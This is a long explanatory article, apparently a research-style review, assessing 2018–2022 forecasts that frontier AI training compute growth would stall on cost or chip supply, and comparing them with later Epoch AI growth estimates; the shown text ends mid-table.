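# The track record of forecasts that AI compute growth would soon stall

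## What is training compute, and what would a stall look like?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The language model GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters. Bigger models and more examples require more operations and have usually improved performance. Researchers therefore treat the size of frontier runs, the largest training runs of their time, as one of the few measurable inputs to progress in AI.

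According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), training compute in the largest runs grew roughly tenfold a year from 2012. Over the next five years, several analysts argued that growth at this pace would soon have to end because a single run would cost more than any company or state would pay, the world would not make enough chips, engineers would fail to keep so many chips working together, or the runs would need too much energy. How accurate their forecasts were depends partly on what they meant by a stall, and they did not all mean the same thing.

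### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the usual definition of a FLOP as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s or FLOPS. Training totals are so large that writers use powers of ten. For example, 1e23 means a 1 followed by 23 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so growth from 1e23 to 1e25 is two orders of magnitude.

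Much of the older literature measures training compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a computer that performs a million billion (1e15) operations per second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. Lohn and Musser (2022) estimate in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a standard laptop would need about a year to do that much. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, or about 3.1e23 FLOP.

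Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) calculated this figure in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* from the 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processed in training. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Computing the corrections afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six per parameter per token. Six times 174.6 billion parameters times 300 billion tokens is 3.14e23. They left out the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, which typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

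Growth rates usually appear as doubling times. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by 3.6/*d* orders of magnitude a year, because one doubling is 0.30 of an order of magnitude and a year holds 12/*d* doublings. A doubling time of 3.4 months therefore means 1.06 orders of magnitude, or about 11.5-fold growth, each year. Moore's law, usually stated as the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, means 0.15 orders of magnitude, or 1.4-fold growth, each year. Small differences between short doubling times produce large differences in growth over several years. Over five years, a quantity grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every six months and about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months.

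Analysts define "training" differently. OpenAI counted the operations used to train a single model, not everything a company's data centres do, and Lohn and Musser left out the compute needed to generate or prepare the data. The boundary has since become harder to draw. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes training as having two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a large amount of text, and in reinforcement learning, it learns tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. A series that covers only pretraining could flatten while total training compute kept rising.

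### The size and cost of a run

When a developer does not publish the details of a model, analysts can estimate its training compute from the hardware. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × duration × share of peak speed achieved

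Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 1e15 FLOP/s, using about 4e25 FLOP in total. At full speed, those chips would have finished in about a month. No run achieves full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Language-model training typically reaches between 20 and 60 per cent of the peak. At 40 per cent, the run would take about ten weeks, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for the largest models.

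A chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation whatever its precision, so switching to shorter numbers raises the FLOP total a given chip can deliver.

Developers can enlarge a run by increasing any of the four factors, but some can grow only so far. Utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a developer who already achieves a third of peak speed can at most triple it. Duration has contributed more. Epoch AI estimates that the time frontier language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but no company will wait indefinitely for a model. Growth by many orders of magnitude therefore has to come mainly from faster chips and from spending more money to buy more of them.

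The cost of a training run is its size divided by price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Lohn and Musser calculated that one of Google's TPU v3 accelerators, which are chips built for machine learning arithmetic, would need about 57 hours to deliver one petaFLOPS-day, at a rental cost of about $450. At that price, training GPT-3 would have cost around $1.65 million. This estimate is deliberately low because it assumes the chips always ran at full speed. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was closer to the truth.

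If chip performance per dollar doubles, the same budget buys a training run twice as large. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, with nearly all of the gain coming after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI weights each operation by its number of bits, so the gain excludes speedups from using shorter numbers. Comparing this figure with growth in plain FLOP counts will therefore overstate how fast costs rise if developers keep cutting precision.

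### OpenAI's "AI and compute"

OpenAI published its analysis on 16 May 2018. It covered well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and for which the researchers could estimate the amount. The series began with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that trained for five or six days on two graphics cards and used roughly 0.006 petaFLOPS-days. AlphaGo Zero, near the end of the series, was a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 1,860 petaFLOPS-days, more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

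OpenAI put the doubling time at 3.4 months. The first version of the post, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, gave 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law. Some early replies therefore use 3.5 months. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012, in line with Moore's law.

OpenAI aimed to estimate each model's compute to within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size hardly matter across a 300,000-fold range. A more serious concern is that a few hand-picked models determine the slope. Dropping AlphaGo Zero does not change it much. Google's 2016 neural translation system, at an estimated 79 petaFLOPS-days, already used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which also implies a doubling about every three and a half months. But this check is weak, because OpenAI's estimate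 for that system includes a guessed factor of about 32 to allow for the production version's larger data set.

Chips became faster over these years, but OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. OpenAI thought this growth could continue because the hardware behind the largest runs cost only "single digit millions of dollars" to buy, companies already owned far more hardware for running finished models, and the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips, and physics to limit their efficiency. But it thought the trend could last "several more years" with enough economic incentive, and called it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't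 continue in the short term". Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more definite, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware technology.

### A formula for the years left

Whether five years was plausible is a matter of arithmetic. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, published two months after OpenAI's post, named the three things that one needs to know: how fast the cost of the largest run is growing, what it costs now, and the most that anyone would spend. If compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year and price-performance by *p*, cost grows by *g* − *p*. The time until cost reaches the cap is then

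years left = log10(budget cap / cost now) / (*g* − *p*)

OpenAI's own numbers provide an example of the formula. If the hardware behind the largest run of 2018 cost $5 million and the cap is the whole trillion dollars that the world spent on hardware each year, the ratio is 200,000, or 5.3 orders of magnitude. With compute growing by 1.06 orders of magnitude a year and price-performance by 0.15, the pace of Moore's law, spending on a single run would reach the cap in 5.8 years. OpenAI wrote that "absolute limits remain far away", and in dollars they were, but on the trend it had just described, a single run would have needed all the world's hardware spending by early 2024.

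A lower cap of $10 billion gives 3.6 years. The time depends on the logarithm of the cap, so even a large error in the cap changes the result little. Raising it tenfold, to $100 billion, adds only 1.1 years. The growth rate of compute matters far more. If compute grows half as fast, at 0.53 orders of magnitude a year, reaching the $10 billion cap takes 8.7 years. The latest figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, from November 2026, are 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020 and 0.17 for price-performance since 2023. At those rates, each tenfold increase in budget lasts nearly two years.

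The cap is the only input that nobody can measure, so it has to be a guess about how much a company or government would be willing to pay. That amount may rise if earlier runs earn money. For a given cap, the formula also gives only the latest date the trend could break. Carey therefore presented his results as upper bounds, since growth could slow much earlier if AI research turned out to be less useful than people hoped.

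Chip supply can also limit training compute. An analyst who expects chips to run out can replace the budget with annual chip production, and price-performance with the growth of that production. Lohn and Musser considered limits on both money and chips, along with the difficulty of managing data traffic between thousands of processors.

### Three meanings of a stall

In the weakest sense, a stall is any growth slower than the 3.4-month doubling trend, even if it is still extremely fast by the standards of other industries. A stronger claim is that growth falls back to the pace of Moore's law. In a 2022 projection, Epoch AI called the time when this happens the reversion date, and modelled the change as a gradual shift from a doubling time of about six months to about 20 months. The strongest claim is that the largest training run stops growing from one year to the next.

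The table shows how far these outcomes diverge over five years if each starts from a run the size of GPT-3 (3.1e23 FLOP).

| Outcome | Doubling time | Growth per year | Largest run after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 3.4-month trend continues | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | 6.4e28 FLOP |
| The trend breaks, but growth stays fast | 6 months (example) | 4-fold | 3.2e26 FLOP |
| Growth falls to the pace of Moore's law | 24 months | 1.4-fold | 1.8e24 FLOP |
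| Growth stops | none | none | 3.1e23 FLOP |

A forecast can be right on one of these meanings and badly wrong on another. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, about five years after GPT-3, took roughly 5e26 FLOP to train. Starting from GPT-3, the 3.4-month doubling trend would have led to a figure more than a hundred times larger, and Moore's law to one nearly three hundred times smaller. An analyst who wrote in 2020 that the trend could not last was therefore correct, but one who wrote that the largest runs would soon grow only as fast as chips improve was wrong.

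A budget cap would not by itself stop training compute from growing. Once spending levels off at the cap, training runs can still grow as fast as price-performance improves, which is roughly the pace of Moore's law. Growth would stop only if price-performance stopped improving or budgets shrank. Carey expected runs to "continue to slowly grow" with Moore's law after the fast trend ended.

Lohn and Musser also expected compute to keep growing, and their dated prediction was only that the old trendline would break within two to three years at the latest. They concluded that AI progress would have to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on scale, and they advised governments to prioritise talent over computing power. Whether that advice holds depends on how much growth slows after the break. If growth slows to the pace of Moore's law, the largest training run will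 be about six times bigger after five years, and the advice follows naturally. If growth slows only to fourfold a year, the largest run will be a thousand times bigger, and scale will remain a strong way to make progress.

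## Why did analysts from 2018 to 2022 expect cost to end the growth?

Most analysts who expected a stall put OpenAI's trend into the formula for the years of growth left, and found that a training run would soon cost more than any company or government could pay. Price-performance took four years or more to improve tenfold, so nearly all the growth in compute had to come from bigger budgets. The analysts disagreed about how big a budget could get, but a hundredfold difference in that limit changed the projected end date by only about two years.

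### Carey's calculation

Carey used OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, at which compute grows tenfold in 0.97 years, and had to estimate the formula's other inputs.

Carey put the cost of the largest run at $10 million, his estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had said the hardware cost up to $35 million, but other projects used it too, so Carey thought AlphaGo Zero's share might be $10 million to $30 million. He also priced the final training run at Google's public cloud rates, which gave $35 million. Guessing that Google's internal costs were a tenth of that, he estimated about $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million for the whole experiment. The two ranges meet at $10 million, which includes the trial runs before the final one.

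He used AI Impacts' range for how fast the price of computation was falling. Price-performance had improved tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, but more recently the improvement had slowed to tenfold in about 12 years.

Carey set one budget cap for companies and another for governments. Amazon and Google had research and development budgets of $22.6 billion and $16.6 billion in 2017, so he assumed a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment. He set the US government's cap at 1 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), or $200 billion. The Manhattan Project had taken about that share at its peak, and NASA had taken about half that share during the Apollo programme. Both caps are generous. A company that spent $20 billion would be putting about a whole year's research budget into a single experiment.

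An increase from $10 million to $20 billion is 2,000-fold, or 3.3 orders of magnitude, and an increase to $200 billion is 4.3 orders of magnitude. Carey calculated that costs would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, so a company would reach $20 billion in 3.7 to 4.6 years and the government would reach $200 billion in 4.9 to 6.0 years. He rounded the company's range to 3.5 to 4.5 years and used its lower end as the start of his headline range of 3.5 to 10 years.

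The 10-year figure comes from a more optimistic case. Carey asked what would happen if chips designed for AI made computation 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual improvement. Those three orders of magnitude would sustain the trend for another three to four years, and adding four years to the government's six gives ten. To last that long, the trend would have needed a government willing to spend 1 per cent of GDP on one experiment, the faster of the two rates of price improvement, and the 1,000-fold gain from new chips. Carey wrote that keeping it up for much more than a decade would require economic output to grow tenfold or more each year.

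### A slip in the footnotes

Carey's footnotes contain a small error. To find the growth in cost, he subtracted the yearly improvement in price-performance from 0.97, which is the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold. He should have subtracted it from the reciprocal, 1.03, which is the number of tenfold increases per year. His figures therefore understate how fast costs rise.

If the price of computation falls tenfold in 12 years, costs grow by 1.03 − 0.08 = 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold every 1.05 years, compared with Carey's 1.13. If it falls tenfold in four years, costs grow by 1.03 − 0.25 = 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold every 1.28 years, compared with his 1.39. His own figures are also inconsistent with each other. In 3.7 years, the trend would multiply compute by about 7,000, while the slower price decline would roughly halve the price of computation.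 A $10 million experiment would then cost about $34 billion, well above the $20 billion cap that it should only just have reached.

| Budget cap | Years left, Carey's figures | Years left, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (a large technology company) | 3.7 to 4.6 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| $200 billion (1 per cent of US GDP) | 4.9 to 6.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| $200 billion, with AI chips 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2 to 10.2 | 7.7 to 9.3 |

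The error changes the result little because 0.97 is so close to 1 that it nearly equals its reciprocal. The corrected headline range is 3.5 to 9.3 years, and its lower end is unchanged only because Carey had rounded 3.7 down to 3.5. His uncertainty about the starting cost matters about as much. If AlphaGo Zero cost $3 million, a company would have had roughly six more months.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman had forecast five more years of growth, which Carey called "a bold prediction according to my models" in a footnote. Carey estimated that companies would have dropped out by then and that the government could continue for at most another year. Brockman's forecast is slightly bolder under the corrected figures, because five years falls in the middle of the government's range.

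### Did a short-lived trend mean slower progress?

OpenAI had presented the growth in compute as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Ben Garfinkel argued for the opposite reading in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a December 2018 post that he revised the following February. He reasoned that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated both how much progress each increase produced and how long the growth could last.

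An observer in 2018 who assumed that compute had followed Moore's law would have thought it grew about sevenfold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and would have attributed the progress of those years to less than one order of magnitude of extra compute. Compute actually grew 300,000-fold, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, so each order of magnitude had produced less than a sixth as much progress as the observer believed. If progress depends on orders of magnitude of compute, a return to the pace of Moore's law would cut compute's yearly contribution to about a seventh of what it had been.

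Garfinkel thought this pessimistic reading should be the default, because people usually see rapidly rising inputs as a bad sign in other fields. Pharmaceutical research spending, for example, has grown exponentially while new drugs have appeared at a steady rate. He wrote that anyone who wanted to treat AI differently should give a clear reason.

Garfinkel considered one such reason, that a system might need some minimum amount of compute to match the human brain and the trend would reach that amount before it ended. He found it hard to make a convincing case for every step of this argument, which requires an estimate of the minimum, a forecast that compute will reach it in time, and reason to think that compute is nearly all a developer needs. He did not estimate separately when the trend would end. He relied on Carey for the claim that it would meet physical and financial limits within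 the decade, so his post is not independent evidence about cost.

*On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also builds on Carey. It estimated that companies the size of Google and Amazon could sustain the trend for roughly another 2.5 years. This is much shorter than Carey's figure, almost entirely because the two estimates start from different dates. The essay assumed that the trend had continued since AlphaGo Zero came out in October 2017, which had used up about a year and a half of the time Carey had allowed. Carey had counted from when he wrote, nine months after AlphaGo Zero appeared.

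The essayist also argued that growth could end earlier if companies kept their research budgets roughly constant, because money for larger experiments would then have to come from other projects, and managers would resist. A footnote weakens this argument, since Amazon and Google were both increasing their research budgets at the time.

The essayist disagreed with Garfinkel about what the limit implied, arguing that nobody could measure the capability of AI systems precisely, so news of higher-than-expected compute might mean that capability was higher too. The essayist put the brain's useful computation at about 1e16 operations per second, or roughly 1e25 FLOP over 18 years. If the trend held, a training run of that size was less than a year away and would cost about $700 million. Even if growth slowed, the essayist expected one within five years, by March 2024. Carey, using a more detailed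 model of the brain, had also expected the trend to pass the compute needed to simulate a brain for 18 years before money ran out. Both expected the trend to end soon, but with enormous training runs before then.

One commenter on the essay objected that if a new use for processors attracted a lot of money, manufacturers would build more factories, and experience with production might push unit costs down. The essayist accepted that Carey's price trend described chips in general and that AI chips would probably improve faster for a while. The objection is relevant to every cost forecast of the period.

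### A lower ceiling from inside the industry

Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, told a conference in July 2019 that Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019). He said the problem was "keeping me up at night". He agreed that more compute still improved results and expected its use to keep growing, but more slowly, because he thought nobody could keep up with a tenfold increase every year.

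Pesenti put figures on this in December, when Knight (2019), in *Is AI Development About to Hit a Wall*, asked him about OpenAI's trend. He said that a top experiment then cost seven figures and that costs were rising tenfold a year, but that they would not reach nine or ten figures because "nobody can afford that". He added that in many ways the field had already hit the wall, and that researchers would have to think about optimisation and getting the most from the compute they had.

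On that trend, the cost would have risen from seven figures ($1 million to $10 million) to nine figures (at least $100 million) in one to two years. Pesenti's ceiling was at least 200 times lower than Carey's cap for a company of the same kind. Carey's cap was what a company could conceivably pay if it spent its whole research budget on one model. Pesenti was speaking as a manager about what his employer and its rivals would find worthwhile, and he gave no calculation. His statement is still the easiest of the period to test, because he named an amount that he said one training run would never cost.

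### The CSET report: pricing the trend

Lohn and Musser published their report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2022, almost four years after OpenAI's post. For simplicity, they first assumed that the price of compute would stay the same and that buyers could get as many chips as they were willing to pay for. They later dropped these assumptions one at a time.

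Lohn and Musser priced the trend at the rental rate for Google's TPUs, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, because cloud prices cover buildings, cooling and maintenance as well as chips. By the end of 2021 the trend implied a largest run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which would have cost more than $450 million. They pointed out that governments had spent more on scientific projects, and they used some of the largest as benchmarks for the costs the trend implied after 2021.

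| Benchmark | Cost | When a run on the trend would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US centre for laser fusion | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | the whole economy's output for a year | June 2026 |

If it doubled every 3.4 months, the cost of a training run would rise from that of the search for the Higgs boson to the annual GDP of the United States in only about three years. Lohn and Musser thought it highly unlikely that anyone would spend a year's GDP on a model, and improbable that anyone would spend even as much as the Higgs search in the near term. They therefore concluded that the trend should break "within two to three years at the latest", if it had not done so already. This deadline was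 generous, since a run on the trend would have cost about $60 billion in January 2024 and about $700 billion a year later.

The Apollo figure looks too high. Lohn and Musser put the programme's annual expense at 2.2 per cent of GDP, but Carey's sources show NASA's entire budget peaking at $4.5 billion in 1966, about 0.55 per cent of that year's GDP of $815 billion. At that share, the benchmark should be roughly $110 billion, and the cost of a run on the trend would have reached it in about March 2024, seven months earlier.

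The dollar price could be too low or too high. It assumes that chips run at full speed, but Lohn and Musser noted that researchers regard 30 to 50 per cent of the peak as the practical maximum. Correcting for this would double or triple costs and bring every date forward by three to six months. However, Carey guessed that Google's own costs were only a tenth of its cloud prices, while Lohn and Musser thought that cloud providers work on fairly narrow margins. If Carey was right, a company that owned its hardware would reach each benchmark about 11 months later. Neither correction would move the date for reaching US GDP beyond 2027.

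### Why cheaper compute hardly helped

Lohn and Musser then allowed for falling prices, but they had reasons to expect little help from cheaper computing. Amazon's rental prices for GPUs had not changed since at least 2017, and Google's had not changed since at least 2019. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, offered only 5 per cent more FLOPS per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. It could run faster on lower-precision numbers, but Lohn and Musser thought this gain was close to its limit. Compute per dollar had doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s, but only every three to five years in the most recent decade.

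If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the cost of a run on the trend would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027, still a delay of less than a year.

Each halving of the price pays for only one more doubling of compute, which takes 3.4 months on this trend, so the five-month delay corresponds to about one and a half halvings and the eleven-month delay to a little over three. A two-year doubling of price-performance takes only 0.15 off the 1.06 orders of magnitude by which cost would otherwise grow each year. A four-year doubling takes off half as much, so cost still grows at 86 to 93 per cent of the original rate. Even when Lohn and Musser assumed that compute per dollar doubled every year, far faster than anything in the historical record, a run on the trend cost more than US GDP by the end of the decade.

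This result depends heavily on the 3.4-month doubling time. If compute doubled only every 12 months, a two-year doubling of price-performance would halve the growth rate of cost and double the time left. Price improvements look negligible in the report because compute grows so much faster than price-performance.

### Running out of chips

The other simplification was to assume that chips would always be available. Lohn and Musser wrote during the chip shortage of 2021, when carmakers were stopping production lines and graphics cards were selling for two or three times their list price. They suggested that the price of computation might even rise as demand outgrew supply. In that case even a large budget would not sustain the trend, because there would be too few chips to buy.

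They estimated the supply in steps:

- Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs in the second quarter of 2021. Nvidia's share was about 15 per cent, or roughly 75 million a year.
- Data centres provided 37 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Assuming that they also took 37 per cent of its units gives 28 million a year.
- Nvidia had about 80 per cent of the market for AI chips in data centres, so the total from all makers was around 35 million a year.

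Accelerators usually last about three years, so the world's data centres would hold about 105 million of them at any time. Lohn and Musser assumed that each could sustain 163 trillion operations per second, the speed Nvidia's engineers had measured on A100s. Running all of them without a break for three years would deliver about 1.6e30 FLOP. A training run that followed the trend would need that much by December 2025. To finish by then, it would have had to start at the end of 2022 and use every one of those accelerators.

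Lohn and Musser knew the estimate was generous. Data-centre chips cost much more than gaming cards, so 37 per cent of revenue must have meant far fewer than 37 per cent of units. Many of the chips they counted were better suited to running finished models than to training new ones, and most were slower than an A100. They accepted these overestimates because they wanted an upper limit and because errors in the count barely change the date. Even with ten times as many chips, the trend would have run out of hardware by December 2026.

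However, the calculation treats chip production as fixed, although the commenter had pointed out in 2019 that buyers with enough money can get manufacturers to build more factories. New factories would do little to delay the end of the 3.4-month trend over three or four years, since production would have to grow about as fast as the trend itself to change the outcome. But they would matter a lot if the estimate were read as a limit on the size of training runs.

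Lohn and Musser also argued that the slowdown might already have begun. On the 3.4-month trend, the largest model at GPT-3's release should have taken about 20,000 petaFLOPS-days to train, but GPT-3 took 3,640. No compute total was published for the Megatron-Turing model, which Nvidia and Microsoft announced in October 2021. Nvidia researchers had estimated that a model almost twice its size would need 42,000 petaFLOPS-days, and even that was about a year behind the trend. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) repeated this reading of the data almost two years later. If this reading is correct, the trend ended long before any budget or chip supply reached its limit, perhaps because developers chose not to spend more, or because of the difficulty of splitting training across thousands of chips, which the 2022 report treats as arguably the main obstacle.

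### What the forecasters committed themselves to

The forecast horizons imply end dates that are close together, although the forecasts assumed very different amounts of money could be available.

| Forecast | Largest budget considered | Latest date for the end of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Carey, July 2018 | $20 billion for a company | January to September 2022 (corrected) |
| Carey, July 2018 | $200 billion for a government | January 2023 to January 2024 (corrected), or late 2027 with much cheaper AI chips |
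| *On AI and Compute*, March 2019 | Carey's cap for a company | about September 2021 |
| Pesenti, December 2019 | less than $100 million | by the end of 2021, as his ceiling implies |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | below US GDP | January 2024 to January 2025 |

Except for Pesenti, these forecasters claimed only that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 or 3.5 months, its cost would pass a given sum by a given date. That claim is nearly arithmetic, and it leaves open how much anyone would spend. Carey did not predict that anyone would run a $20 billion experiment in 2022, or that companies would refuse to pay for one. When Epoch AI reused his method in 2022 with a slower growth rate, it calculated that the growth could last much longer.

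By Lohn and Musser's own figures, there were enough money and chips for a training run more than 1,000 times the size of GPT-3's. They estimated that a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or about 3.9e25 FLOP, and cost about $200 million. One with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 GPUs a year to train, only 0.2 per cent of their estimate of annual supply, and cost over $2 billion, which they judged to be well within the means of a state. They expected slower growth after the break but gave no rate for it.

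## How fast has frontier training compute grown?

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year since about 2018, doubling every five to six months. Researchers took several years to settle on this rate, and earlier estimates of the doubling time ranged from 3.4 months to two years or more. Analysts disagreed more about which runs to count and what start date to use than about the size of each run.

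### The flat years after AlphaGo Zero

In early 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Lyzhov's central comparison, as summarised in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), was that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. OpenAI's totals for the two models give a ratio of just under 2.

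Lyzhov estimated that by April 2021 a run on the trend line would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. The line that Lohn and Musser drew implies about 50 times as much for the same month. Compute on this trend doubles every 3.4 months, so the two estimates roughly agree.

Lyzhov was right about those three years, but growth was much faster over the next three. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept doubling only every two years after GPT-3, it would have reached about 8e23 FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, took an estimated 2e25 FLOP, about 25 times as much.

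Growth looks flat partly because this stretch starts with DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large training run for its time. In the data that Sevilla and colleagues collected, its predecessor AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system when it appeared in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October, used twice as much as AlphaGo Master, mostly to simulate the games that produced its training data. The rest of the field took almost four years to catch up, and no model used more compute than AlphaGo Zero until August 2021.

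GPT-3 never held the record for training compute in this data, so its estimate for AlphaGo Zero must be at least about twice OpenAI's. A twofold disagreement about one model is normal in this field, but whether the largest run grew at all between 2017 and mid-2021 depends on this one.

### A larger sample

OpenAI had fitted its line to 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123, published between 1952 and 2022. Each had to involve learning, report experiments, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. The researchers then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute against publication date.

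"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022) found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to Moore's law. After that, it doubled every 5.7 months, or grew 4.3-fold a year, across 72 models of typical size for their time. Across 16 much larger models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, it doubled every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3-fold a year.

When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their larger sample to the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months across 31 models, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. OpenAI had measured growth in those years correctly but wrongly expected that pace to last.

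Their fits for later years depend a good deal on where the line begins. Fitting all 62 models from December 2017 to February 2022 gives a doubling time of 4.5 months. That is only a little slower than in the earlier period, but a single fit to both periods gives 5.7 months, slower than either alone, because the two lines do not join up. The earlier line ends at about 1e21 FLOP, and the later one starts at about 5e19, twenty times lower. The later sample is also much denser, with about 15 models a year against six, so it probably includes more modest research projects. The average over "notable" models therefore partly reflects which models were included.

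### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for the slowdown. One was that a single trend had slowed after 2017. The other was that companies with much bigger budgets had started a separate trend of very large models in late 2015, while everyone else continued the earlier trend. In that case, OpenAI had mistaken a jump between two trends for rapid growth along one. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation because the single trend had failed to predict anything after 2017, but they wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

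The boundary between the groups was partly a matter of judgement. The researchers first picked out the very large models by eye, then set a cutoff that reproduced their selection, at 0.76 standard deviations above the average logarithm of compute for models of about the same date. Lowering the cutoff to 0.54 lengthened the doubling time of the large models only modestly, from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

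The small number of very large models is a more serious problem. One version of the fit, using 19 of them since 2016, gave a 95 per cent interval of 7.9 to 25.6 months for the doubling time, which includes the 24 months of Moore's law. So when Lohn and Musser published in January 2022, the best data on the largest runs were consistent both with growth that had already slowed to the pace of Moore's law and with growth of nearly threefold a year.

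The two trends could not both have continued for long. The fitted line for the very large models was about 1,300 times above the line for ordinary models in 2016 but only 30 times above it in early 2022. At those rates, the ordinary models would have caught up by about 2027. For the gap to persist, growth had to speed up for the largest models or slow down for the ordinary ones, and it sped up for the largest. Extending the 9.9-month doubling trend for the very large models from early 2022 gives about 2e24 FLOP for March 2023, a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4.

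Sevilla and colleagues suggested four causes for the slower growth among the largest models: the chip shortage, the difficulty of building infrastructure for very large runs, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not disclosed. The first three are close to the constraints that Lohn and Musser expected to end the trend, but they did not prevent a return to fast growth.

The AlphaGo models also distort the series of record-setting runs, which includes a model only if it was larger than every earlier one. When Sevilla and colleagues excluded the two largest AlphaGo models, the number of records after 2016 rose from seven to nine, and the share of the variation explained by a straight line rose from 66 to 93 per cent. The doubling time in their table fell from 8.5 to 7.5 months, although their text describes the 8.5-month figure as about a year.

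### The estimates settle at four to five times a year

Epoch AI, which considers the 2022 paper its own earlier work, repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. It dropped the distinction between regular and large-scale models and defined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. This definition doesn't require choosing a cutoff by eye and is less affected by a single extreme training run.

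The training compute of frontier models, on this definition, grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. A trend that slows around 2018 fitted the data much better than a constant growth rate. Growth after the slowdown was 4.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Including the two large AlphaGo models, which that estimate leaves out, lowers it to 3.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI offered a tentative explanation for the slowdown. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond roughly 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer. If that is right, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend was bound to end once researchers had used up the spare computing power, well before anyone reached the limit of what they could afford.

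Language models went through a similar catch-up a little later. Training compute for the ten largest grew much faster than the frontier as a whole until they reached it around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3. From then until May 2024 it grew about fivefold a year, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Training compute for the largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also grew about fivefold a year, and for Meta's about sevenfold.

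As a check, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and asked what its growth rates would have predicted for the two largest models then known.

| Model | Estimated compute | At 4-fold a year from GPT-3 | At 5-fold a year from GPT-3 |
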